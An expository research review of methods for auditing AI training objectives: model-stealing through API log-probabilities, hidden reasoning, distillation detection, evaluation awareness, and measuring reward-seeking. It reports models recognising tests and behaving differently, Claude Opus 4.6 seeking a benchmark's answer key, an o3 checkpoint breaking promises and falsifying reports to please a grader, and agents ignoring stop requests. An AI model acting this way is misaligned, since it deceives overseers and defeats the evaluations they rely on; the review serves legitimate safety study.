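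Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the hidden dimension, d, of two older OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048) and recovered the final layer of both, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. They also found d for gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated d for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

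The size of a layer doesn't reveal what a developer rewarded, but Finlayson and colleagues also found a way for auditors to detect some changes to a model. The set of outputs that W allows is distinctive enough to tell successive checkpoints of one small model apart. If a model's outputs change but this set doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set changes too, the provider has probably retrained the final layer. In principle, an outsider who noticed that a coding product had stopped mentioning goblins could have used this method to check whether the provider had added an instruction or retrained the model.

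OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers suggested, among other defences, forbidding requests that combine log-probabilities with token biases. OpenAI had already imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", an option that returns the prompt along with the answer. That combination had been a simple way to score a supplied text. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI's response to the leak relied on the method being too slow without log-probabilities. They would have preferred providers to keep log-probabilities available so that customers could check for unannounced changes.

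Besides these restrictions, which remove data, Carlini and colleagues suggested that a provider could supply false data by padding the final layer, so that outsiders would measure a larger model than the real one. They tried this on a small open model and did not report that any company had adopted it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic provide in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through its API in September 2026 without log-probabilities. According to OpenAI, the model also doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p, and customers can't set its reasoning effort to "none". In its note, OpenAI lists these as changes to consider when switching models and gives no reason for them.

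The restriction on log-probabilities seems to be older than Astra, though the evidence comes from customers. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview, which came out in 2024. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra doesn't have that setting, so this workaround isn't available there.

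Anthropic has gradually shown less of its models' reasoning. Its older documentation page, *extended thinking*, states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that Claude 4 models returned summaries, with full output available in rare cases through the sales team. According to the current page, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, but customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, return no readable reasoning by default, although customers still pay for every token of it. These models may refuse if a customer asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

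Anthropic says that leaving out the summary of a model's reasoning lets the answer start sooner, and that summarising the reasoning provides its benefits while "preventing misuse". The company doesn't define misuse there, but copying the model is an obvious candidate. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give an idea of how much reasoning helps a copier. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,000 answers from each of several teacher models. Its score on a maths benchmark rose from 39.8% to 53.4% with answers from GPT-OSS-120B that included reasoning, but only to 42.6% with answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning. The teachers differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

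### Naming a teacher with and without its reasoning

The purpose of that study was to catch copying. It starts from a suspected student S, an earlier copy R from before the suspected training, and text from each candidate teacher T. For each piece of text y, the score is

f = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token. A high score means that the student finds the text much more predictable than the earlier copy did. The candidate whose text scores highest is the likely teacher.

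Subtracting the earlier copy's result matters because some writing is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students on text from three known teachers, and the method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. When they used the student's log-probabilities alone, they failed to identify the teacher for any student trained on text from GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B. In a separate test on one small model, they could identify each teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples.

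They then tested the method on seven public models that other groups had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. From ten candidates, the method identified R1 as the source for all seven. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified R1 for none of them.

Guessing would be right about one time in ten, so zero correct out of seven suggests that something biased the method towards the wrong candidates. This probably happened because the students had learned to write long passages of reasoning. On one set of prompts, R1's output averaged 5,086 words with its reasoning and 284 without. Rawat and colleagues describe hiding only R1's reasoning, so the method was apparently comparing R1's short answers with the full reasoning of other candidates such as QwQ-32B-Preview. An auditor who compares one teacher whose reasoning is hidden with several whose reasoning is visible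 could therefore accuse an innocent developer. The researchers warn of this bias in their own results for GPT-OSS, where OpenAI's o1 ranked low as a possible teacher but only summaries of its reasoning were available.

Final answers can be enough to identify a teacher model. The method identified Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher of all seven of its students, which had learned from ordinary answers. The auditor needs the same kind of text that the student learned from. If a provider hides its reasoning from everyone, an outside copier has to train on the answers and summaries that the auditor can also get. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's summaries and answers, and all four picked up a measurable preference for the unusual characters that o1 tends to use. The preference was stronger than in any of nine comparison models that were unlikely to have learned from o1.

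The zero is therefore most relevant when the student's developer had access to reasoning traces that the auditor can't see. This is true of a company that distils its own large model into a cheaper one, and of a copier who collected traces before the provider began to hide them. The first case is fairly common; OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as a distilled reasoning model.

All seven successes involved students of the same teacher, so they are limited evidence about other teachers. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than picking the best candidate, and it requires a cut-off score. The cut-off that worked best on the 19 controlled students was right in only 15 of 28 tests on the public models, while one fitted to other students of R1 was right in 26 of 28. Among the controlled students, accuracy fell from 83% to 61% when the teacher was missing from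 the examples used to set the cut-off. An auditor who suspects a new teacher may have no suitable examples.

The method also requires the student's developer to provide log-probabilities for supplied text from both the student and a suitable earlier copy. In practice, this usually requires open weights. With one student, using a base model instead of an instruction-tuned model as the earlier copy reduced the success rate for one teacher from 100% to zero. An auditor of a commercial student would have to use a method that needs only text, such as SCOUT.

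### Is hidden reasoning now the greater loss?

Withholding reasoning traces is probably a greater loss than withholding log-probabilities when an auditor wants to know what a developer rewarded. Log-probabilities mostly reduce the number of samples needed to measure behaviour, and they have never been enough to identify a training objective. When a model reasons before answering, they are also less useful for estimating how often it will give a particular answer. A trace can suggest a hypothesis that the auditor would not otherwise have thought of. When an agent ignores a stop request, a log-probability of −0.02 for "continue" shows only that this choice was very likely. If the agent writes in its trace that unfinished work will score zero, the auditor knows to vary how unfinished work is scored in the next experiment.

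How much is lost when an auditor sees only a summary of the reasoning depends on what the auditor is looking for. A summary was enough to show Claude Opus 4.6 shifting its estimate of giraffe spots to help a good cause. But because another model writes the summary, its phrasing is poor evidence of how the first model writes. Some detectors of training problems look for repeated wording, which may also come from the summariser. The auditor also can't tell whether the summary left out an odd remark about a grader.

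There are two reasons not to overestimate the loss. First, training can shape a reasoning trace, so the trace may not give the real cause of a behaviour, and a developer can discourage a model from mentioning its objective. Second, the distillation result concerns the identity of a model's teacher rather than its training objective. No study has measured how well auditors infer a training objective from the same set of models with full traces, with summaries and with final answers alone. For now, the claim that auditors lose more when reasoning is hidden rests on what traces have revealed in individual cases.

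### Is withholding a sign of concealment?

Withholding a model's reasoning is weak evidence that its developer rewarded something embarrassing, because developers also withhold reasoning to avoid being copied. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of developers with an objective to hide withhold reasoning, and 90% of the others do too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing a developer withhold reasoning would raise the probability that it has such an objective from 50% to only 51%. Any practice that most providers share for commercial reasons will give a ratio close to 1. Withholding log-probabilities is also weak evidence, because providers have had a security reason to restrict them since 2024.

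Refusing to show the traces to an auditor in confidence would be more informative than withholding them from customers. Fear of copying explains why a company won't give raw reasoning to millions of customers, but it is a weaker explanation for refusing a few reviewers who have signed an agreement not to train on it. Anthropic was once willing to discuss full access with individual customers, so exceptions are at least practical. The refusal could still come from legal caution or a shortage of staff, and an auditor would want to know whether the company had given anyone else the same access.

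## Can a model recognise a probe and change its answer?

An agent that stops when an auditor stages a stop request may always stop, or it may stop only when it detects a test. To hide a signature in this way, a model must register that the prompt is a test, identify what the test is for, prefer a different answer for that reason, and produce that answer consistently. "Prefer" means only that recognising the test makes the other answer more likely. The probability that a single trial hides the behaviour is

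h = r × u × p × c

where r is the probability of registering the test, and u, p and c are the probabilities of the later steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. A model that managed each step 70% of the time would hide the behaviour in only about 24% of trials. This is a simplification, since a model with a general habit of caution in tests wouldn't need to identify the purpose.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising an evaluation from saying so and from acting on it. Researchers often count remarks such as "this looks like a test" because they are easy to observe, but making such a remark is not one of the four steps. A model can recognise a test without saying so, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

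### Telling a test from ordinary use

The best evidence on frontier models comes from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. A record's score is

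P(eval) = (1/K) Σ v_k

where K is the number of questions and v_k is 1 if the answer to question k was "evaluation" and 0 otherwise. The AUC, here the probability that a random evaluation record scores higher than a random ordinary one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

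Some of this apparent recognition comes from the materials. All the models rated ordinary sessions written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Using a fixed set of questions could also lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The models could also read whole sessions, whereas an agent under test has to act before the session ends. Treating the results as an upper bound assumes that the models answer honestly. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models raise the question themselves or act on the answer.

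Smaller models often recognise the format of a prompt rather than whether it is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat records, 24 of them beat chance at recognising tests, and the best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then varied format and purpose separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked casual. The best AUC fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it labelled almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

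Larger models seem to use more of the context. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons were about formatting and artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion, about 60% were, and another 35% or so were remembered benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. Stated reasons can be wrong, but an analysis of which words influenced the classification showed a similar pattern. The most influential 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in a small Phi-3 model and about 45% in a larger one. Removing the multiple-choice options therefore probably won't be enough to disguise a test from a frontier model.

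### What the activations contain and what the model says

Recognition can also be visible inside a model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was dealing with a real user or an evaluator. The researchers then computed

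v = average of [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

where a(x⁺) and a(x⁻) are the activations at the end of the real-user prompt and the evaluator prompt. The direction v could then score any new prompt. At the best layer of each model, it separated questions from an honesty benchmark from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Other layers were often much worse, and the two sets of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, so this is only moderate evidence that the models represent the test itself.

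The models rarely said they had noticed a test. A judge model, scoring from 0 to 3, found no stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Such remarks were at most weakly related to how much a prompt looked like a test internally. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than for a random direction.

The number of remarks counted depends heavily on the judge's scoring scale. When Heidari and colleagues had the same answers rescored from 0 to 100, the share of Olmo 3 answers scoring above zero rose from 3–6% to 57–67% across all post-trained checkpoints. Many answers that showed no awareness on the first scale scored above 75 on the second. Auditors should therefore be wary of comparing rates of stated awareness between studies.

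Nayan and colleagues found a similar gap between activations and answers. Rewording a set of test questions cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at recognising them from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a linear probe still separated the reworded questions almost perfectly. Across their 37 models, only one of 15 correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness was significant, so a model's score on one measure does little to predict its score on another.

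Publishing a test may be enough to make it recognisable. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a prompt formatted like those in a well-known 2024 experiment, in which a fictional company called Jones Foods wanted the model to play down animal welfare. The finished model's answer didn't mention the experiment, but a tool that describes internal activations in words produced references to Jones Foods and to December 2024, the month the experiment was published. An auditor who reuses a famous shutdown scenario could get an answer shaped by what the model has read about that scenario, without any sign of this in the text.

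### Working out what the test is for

A model can recognise a benchmark and still describe the benchmark's purpose as something other than testing. GPT-5.4 gave apparently contradictory answers about some of the records in EvalDetectBench, which came from software and office tasks. It usually answered that the records came from an evaluation, but when asked about the motive behind them, it almost always answered that someone wanted practical work done.

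The purpose a model infers for a test can affect how it responds. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined remarks about testing in Qwen3-32B's reasoning on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its boundaries. The content of a request could influence both the remark and the answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the remark affected the answer.

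When a model recognises a probe, its answer can exaggerate a signature of training as well as hide it. An agent will probably stop if it thinks a staged request to stop is a test of obedience. If it thinks the request is a distraction in a test of persistence, it may carry on, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that its developer had rewarded it only for finishing tasks.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

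Heidari and colleagues summarise a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), which suggests that recognising a test often doesn't change a model's answer. The study compared answers where open reasoning models had themselves remarked on being tested with answers where they hadn't. It also inserted such remarks into the models' reasoning and let them continue. Both comparisons showed at most a limited effect on benchmark behaviour.

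This is good evidence against treating every such remark as a sign of a spoiled test, but weaker evidence that recognition is harmless. If a model has already recognised the test, inserting a sentence about being tested adds little. Remarks about different kinds of test could also shift behaviour in opposite directions, making the average effect small, as the FORTRESS result would suggest.

Other experiments did find changes. According to Heidari and colleagues, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) showed that saying it was being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) showed that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content. The model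 then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Such interventions can have side effects, but the result is what one would expect if the model had been behaving better because it recognised tests.

In one case, recognising an evaluation made a model's behaviour worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. After its searches failed, it sometimes inferred that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and tried to get the encrypted answer key. Heidari and colleagues, citing an account by Coleman (2026), report that it succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems (about 0.16%) and tried but failed on another 16.

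The direction of the effect also varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adjusting test-related activations significantly changed safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. When Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded more often, and when they pushed them towards "deployment", the requests succeeded less often. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better in tests. The change was 7.5 percentage points.

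Telling a model that it is being tested is a poor substitute for having it recognise a test itself. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models and found that they complied with 18.0% on average. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said instead that the situation was real. If the models were behaving well only because of the grader, saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps both statements made the requests seem more serious. The models that were best at recognising tests changed their behaviour least in response to such statements.

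A model's remarks about being tested, made in its reasoning, also don't reliably show which answers the test has influenced. In *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent researcher reports that the wording of prompts predicted changes in refusals better than the models' statements that they were being tested. The analysis covers six models but is correlational.

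### An evaluator that gave no verdict

According to an Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues, a third-party evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on LessWrong, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* lists Apollo's review of Claude Opus 4.6 among the external reviews in which the problem has appeared.

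The decision shows that the evaluator couldn't rule out that the model behaved better because of the test, not that it did. That doubt is enough to undermine a clean result. Fewer remarks about being tested would not necessarily have solved the problem. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, even though the company's measure of stated awareness had improved since the previous model. Anthropic still reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" for the later Claude Opus 4.8.

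### How consistent would the hiding have to be?

Suppose a model rewarded only for finishing tasks ignores 20% of genuine stop requests in ordinary use, and a model with another objective ignores 2%. If recognising a test cuts the first model's rate by nine tenths and doesn't change the second's, both will ignore 2% of requests in tests, and the auditor can't tell them apart. If it cuts both rates by nine tenths, they fall to 2% and 0.2%. The first model still ignores requests ten times as often, but the auditor needs about ten times as many trials to show it as at the original rates.

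Concealment that works nine times out of ten also leaves evidence, since a hundred or so independent trials would usually include at least one ignored request. But repeating a single prompt may not give independent trials. Heidari and colleagues describe work by Aranguri (2026) in which signs of evaluation awareness were present before the model wrote any reasoning, which suggests that the prompt largely determines whether a model will mention a test. If recognition works the same way, a model that recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it every time. It would then be much more informative to test a hundred different situations than to repeat one a hundred times.

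### Is test recognition itself a trace of training?

Reinforcement learning can make models mention tests more often. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Heidari and colleagues report a large increase after reinforcement learning for capabilities, without any training against scheming. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

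The cleanest comparison is between two open models, OLMo 3 32B Think and its successor, OLMo 3.1. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bharadwaj notes that they have the same base model and training data. The difference is that OLMo 3.1 was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, which roughly doubled the rate of stated awareness.

An auditor still couldn't use a high rate as proof of reinforcement learning, because other training stages raise it too. The table shows the share of answers in which Heidari and colleagues found any sign of stated awareness on the 0–3 scale.

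| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Finished Think model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning alone produced a higher rate than the full training. In the larger model, the last stage made a clear difference. Someone with only the finished models could not have worked out from these rates which stages each had gone through, let alone what the developer rewarded.

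### When reasoning hides a change

A model can also give clean answers for reasons unrelated to detecting a test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers, and measured how often each copy declined resources or powers that its task didn't require. With reasoning switched off, the copy trained on three-quarters harmful answers declined 30.4 percentage points less often than the copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

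The same thing happened, to a smaller degree, with questions about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified. The gap was 10.5 points without reasoning and 2.5 points with up to 4,096 tokens of it. The reasoning didn't seem to conceal bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of the self-interest replies that Kaplan checked had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler appeared to hide some of the change, though this finding is less certain.

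Kaplan also looked for an effect of evaluation awareness. Judge models rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Among 30 questions on self-interest, answers to those that looked most like tests changed no less than answers to the others. This is the closest existing evidence on whether recognition hides the effects of training, and it is somewhat reassuring. But nearly all of the questions looked like tests, so the comparison can't show much about how the model would answer an ordinary request. The changes also came from training the model to imitate examples, and a model trained with rewards might respond differently.

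An auditor who can switch a model's reasoning off should test the model with reasoning on and off. If the answers differ, evaluation awareness is only one possible cause.

### Which signatures are exposed?

No study has compared how well recognisable and ordinary-looking tests reveal a training objective. The ratings in the next table are inferred from the evidence on each step, assuming that the model can't see the auditor's other conversations.

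| Signature | Does the prompt look like a test? | What the model would have to change | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little variety in repeated stories | Seldom | The spread of answers over separate conversations | Low |
| A teacher's style | Seldom | Grammar and phrasing throughout | Low |
| Similar answers to training problems | Often, if the problems come from a known benchmark | The spread of solutions over separate attempts | Low to moderate |
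| Bias between two versions of a prompt | Sometimes | Its answer relative to one in another conversation | Moderate |
| Exploiting a faulty unit test | Sometimes | A single action | Moderate to high |
| Ignoring a staged stop request | Often | A single action | High |
| Describing its own training or motives | Usually | A single statement | High |

A request for a story looks like an ordinary user message. A very bare prompt may still look like a benchmark question, but a single request doesn't reveal that the auditor is measuring variety. Even a model that inferred this would have trouble adjusting its answers, because it would have to spread them across conversations it can't see. Jang, Kim and Lee found that post-trained models do this badly even when told to.

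A staged shutdown dilemma is easier for a model to recognise than a test for low variety, because it often contains an unusual conflict and its purpose is easy to guess. The model can then hide the signature with one acceptable choice. Unfortunately, the signatures that are safest from recognition are mostly the least informative about the objective. Low variety has many causes and barely distinguishes one objective from another, while an agent's willingness to abandon unfinished work is much better evidence because it bears directly on whether the developer rewarded only completion.

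Testing whether a model exploits a faulty unit test may be a useful compromise, because coding is a normal use of these models and the behaviour is plausibly linked to rewards for passing tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in a task's specification, and its sample included four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models very rarely mentioned being tested, but according to the study they may sometimes recognise a test without revealing it.

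### Making a stop request look ordinary

There is some evidence on how to make a staged test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave and found that awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing system-prompt instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

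A faulty setup can also reveal that a task is a test. Anthropic found that in its training environments, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes raised the possibility that it was being tested when a task seemed impossible. In one case the database was empty, and in another the theorem it had to prove was false. So an auditor needs to check that the agent's tools work and that the agent could finish the task if nobody interrupted it.

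Where the important information appears may also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models hints about which answer somebody preferred. The average rate of stated awareness was 2.7% when the hint was in the user's message and 0.9% when it came from a tool. For Kimi K2.6, the difference was 8.7 percentage points. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness in safety tests by the laboratory Neo Research, although that measure isn't directly comparable.

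A more ordinary version of the shutdown test would therefore put a routine stop request from an authorised operator into a long job with working tools and no dramatic stakes. The ShutdownMod experiments came fairly close by inserting requests into recorded work sessions. An agent that didn't mention a test might still have noticed it. The auditor could get a rough upper limit on recognition by showing the finished session to the same model in a new conversation and asking whether it came from an evaluation.

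The direct experiment would be to give models trained for known objectives the same stop request in two versions, one recognisable as a probe and one that looks ordinary. If models hide the traces of their training when they recognise a probe, those rewarded only for finishing tasks should ignore the ordinary version much more often than the recognisable one. Models also rewarded for stopping should behave much more similarly across the two versions. Without this second group, the auditor could mistake an effect of the wording for concealment, since even telling models that a situation is real changes how they behave.

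## Can reward-seeking be measured without the model recognising the test?

An agent may stop when asked because it follows its operators, or because it expects a grader to reward stopping. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs in training or in a test. When graders reward the same behaviour that operators want, ordinary tests can't distinguish the two explanations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by using training to change what models had learned about their grader, so the test prompts did not have to mention it.

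A model is called reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model acts on as if it were true. A high score alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking. In one older experiment, a program learned to drive a boat in circles and collect points instead of finishing a race, without any concept of a grader. Reward-seeking is a way the finished model may have responded to a training objective, not a training objective itself.

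### Why not put the belief in the prompt?

The easiest test is to add a sentence about the grader to the prompt. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by stating in short coding tasks which style the grader preferred and which style users or OpenAI's leadership preferred. They found that these prompts could detect reward-seeking but couldn't rank models by it. An early and a late checkpoint of o3 both favoured the grader's preferred style, but the late one did so no more strongly, and often less. The result also depended on where the statement appeared. GPT-5.5 clearly followed the grader when the statement was in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it was in the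 user's message.

The likely problem is that an open conflict between named authorities looks like a test. One model chose the style that users preferred because it thought graders would reward it, so its answer seemed to follow users even though its reasoning was about satisfying the grader. OpenAI reports that by the end of o3's capabilities training, the model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. The late checkpoint also followed prompt instructions less reliably in general, which would weaken its response to the statement whether or not it had recognised the test.

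The case against the prompt method is partly circular, because Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to rise during training and counted the method's failure to find a rise against it. The method's results also change with the position of a sentence, which is a better reason to distrust it because it doesn't depend on their expectation.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

They instead fine-tuned models on invented memos, news articles and textbooks that treat a claim as true. Marks and colleagues used the same technique to build a model that pleases reward models.

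One of the claims concerned two ways to build a list in the programming language Python. A for-loop adds the items one at a time over several lines, and a list comprehension does the same job in a single expression. The results are identical, so correctness gives a model no reason to prefer either. The measurement then has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
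2. A language model expands each half of this description into about 4,600 documents. These describe what the grader or the users prefer but never show an AI system writing in either style, because the model might simply copy the system.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in all.
4. They fine-tune a second copy on the reverse, with a grader that rewards for-loops and users who prefer comprehensions.
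5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The difference is

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer g) − R(grader prefers g, users prefer f)

where f is comprehensions, g is for-loops and R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with users.

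When averaging over several styles, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate R to its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly further before it reaches the limit. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 50% to 67%.

Testing a single copy would leave other explanations open. A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time may have favoured them all along, and reversing the preferences in a second copy cancels out that habit. The model may also draw conclusions about one authority from documents about another. In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about an invented EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Because of this "belief transfer",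 behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. If the documents give two authorities opposite preferences, the model cannot please both.

### A growing gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, taken during the reinforcement learning that trained its capabilities and before any safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which was included as a control because the model had little reason to favour it. Six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

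Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint for all three pairs that included the grader. For the other three pairs, which served as controls, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The gap between users and EU law probably grew too (the estimated probability was 98%), but by much less. The later checkpoints had therefore not just become more responsive to authorities in general.

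The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown was only 17%.

The late checkpoint referred to the documents more often in its reasoning, so perhaps it remembered them better. The gap still grew when the researchers repeated the analysis with only those answers whose reasoning recalled the grader's preferences correctly, but on ten of the 14 tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the preferences almost perfectly.

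The probabilities also account only for variation between answers, not between fine-tuning runs, because each rate came from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell between 82% and 86%, which is reassuring, although the five runs shared most of their documents.

All of these results come from one training run, and outsiders never had access to the checkpoints. OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. In a similar test with odd and even numbers, the released model followed the hint about the grader less often than the late checkpoint did. It is unclear whether safety training removed the tendency or masked it.

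### Promises that depended on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The model then faced a coding task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, but to get the necessary rights it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and broke it. The last column is calculated from the rates.

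| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. After working out that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, it made the promise and then broke it. The same difference between the checkpoints appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports.

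The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after being taught that the grader rewards lying, about as often as before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, cutting the rate to 9%. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, but weaker evidence that such a belief can make an honest model dishonest.

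The same design could show why an agent stops when asked. One copy would learn that the grader rewards finished work and that the developer wants agents to stop on request, and the other would learn the reverse. One of the 14 coding tasks included a shutdown that the agent could sabotage, but the researchers scored only the style of the agent's code.

### Does the method find the right authority?

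To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. The copy trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

The copy trained to please users gave less convincing results, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and this copy had learned its new role least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority only 82% of the time, while the other two copies named the authority they were trained to please 99% and 94% of the time. Training had moved it towards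 users on all four sets of tasks, but an auditor who tested only the finished copy could have wrongly concluded that its developer had trained it to please graders.

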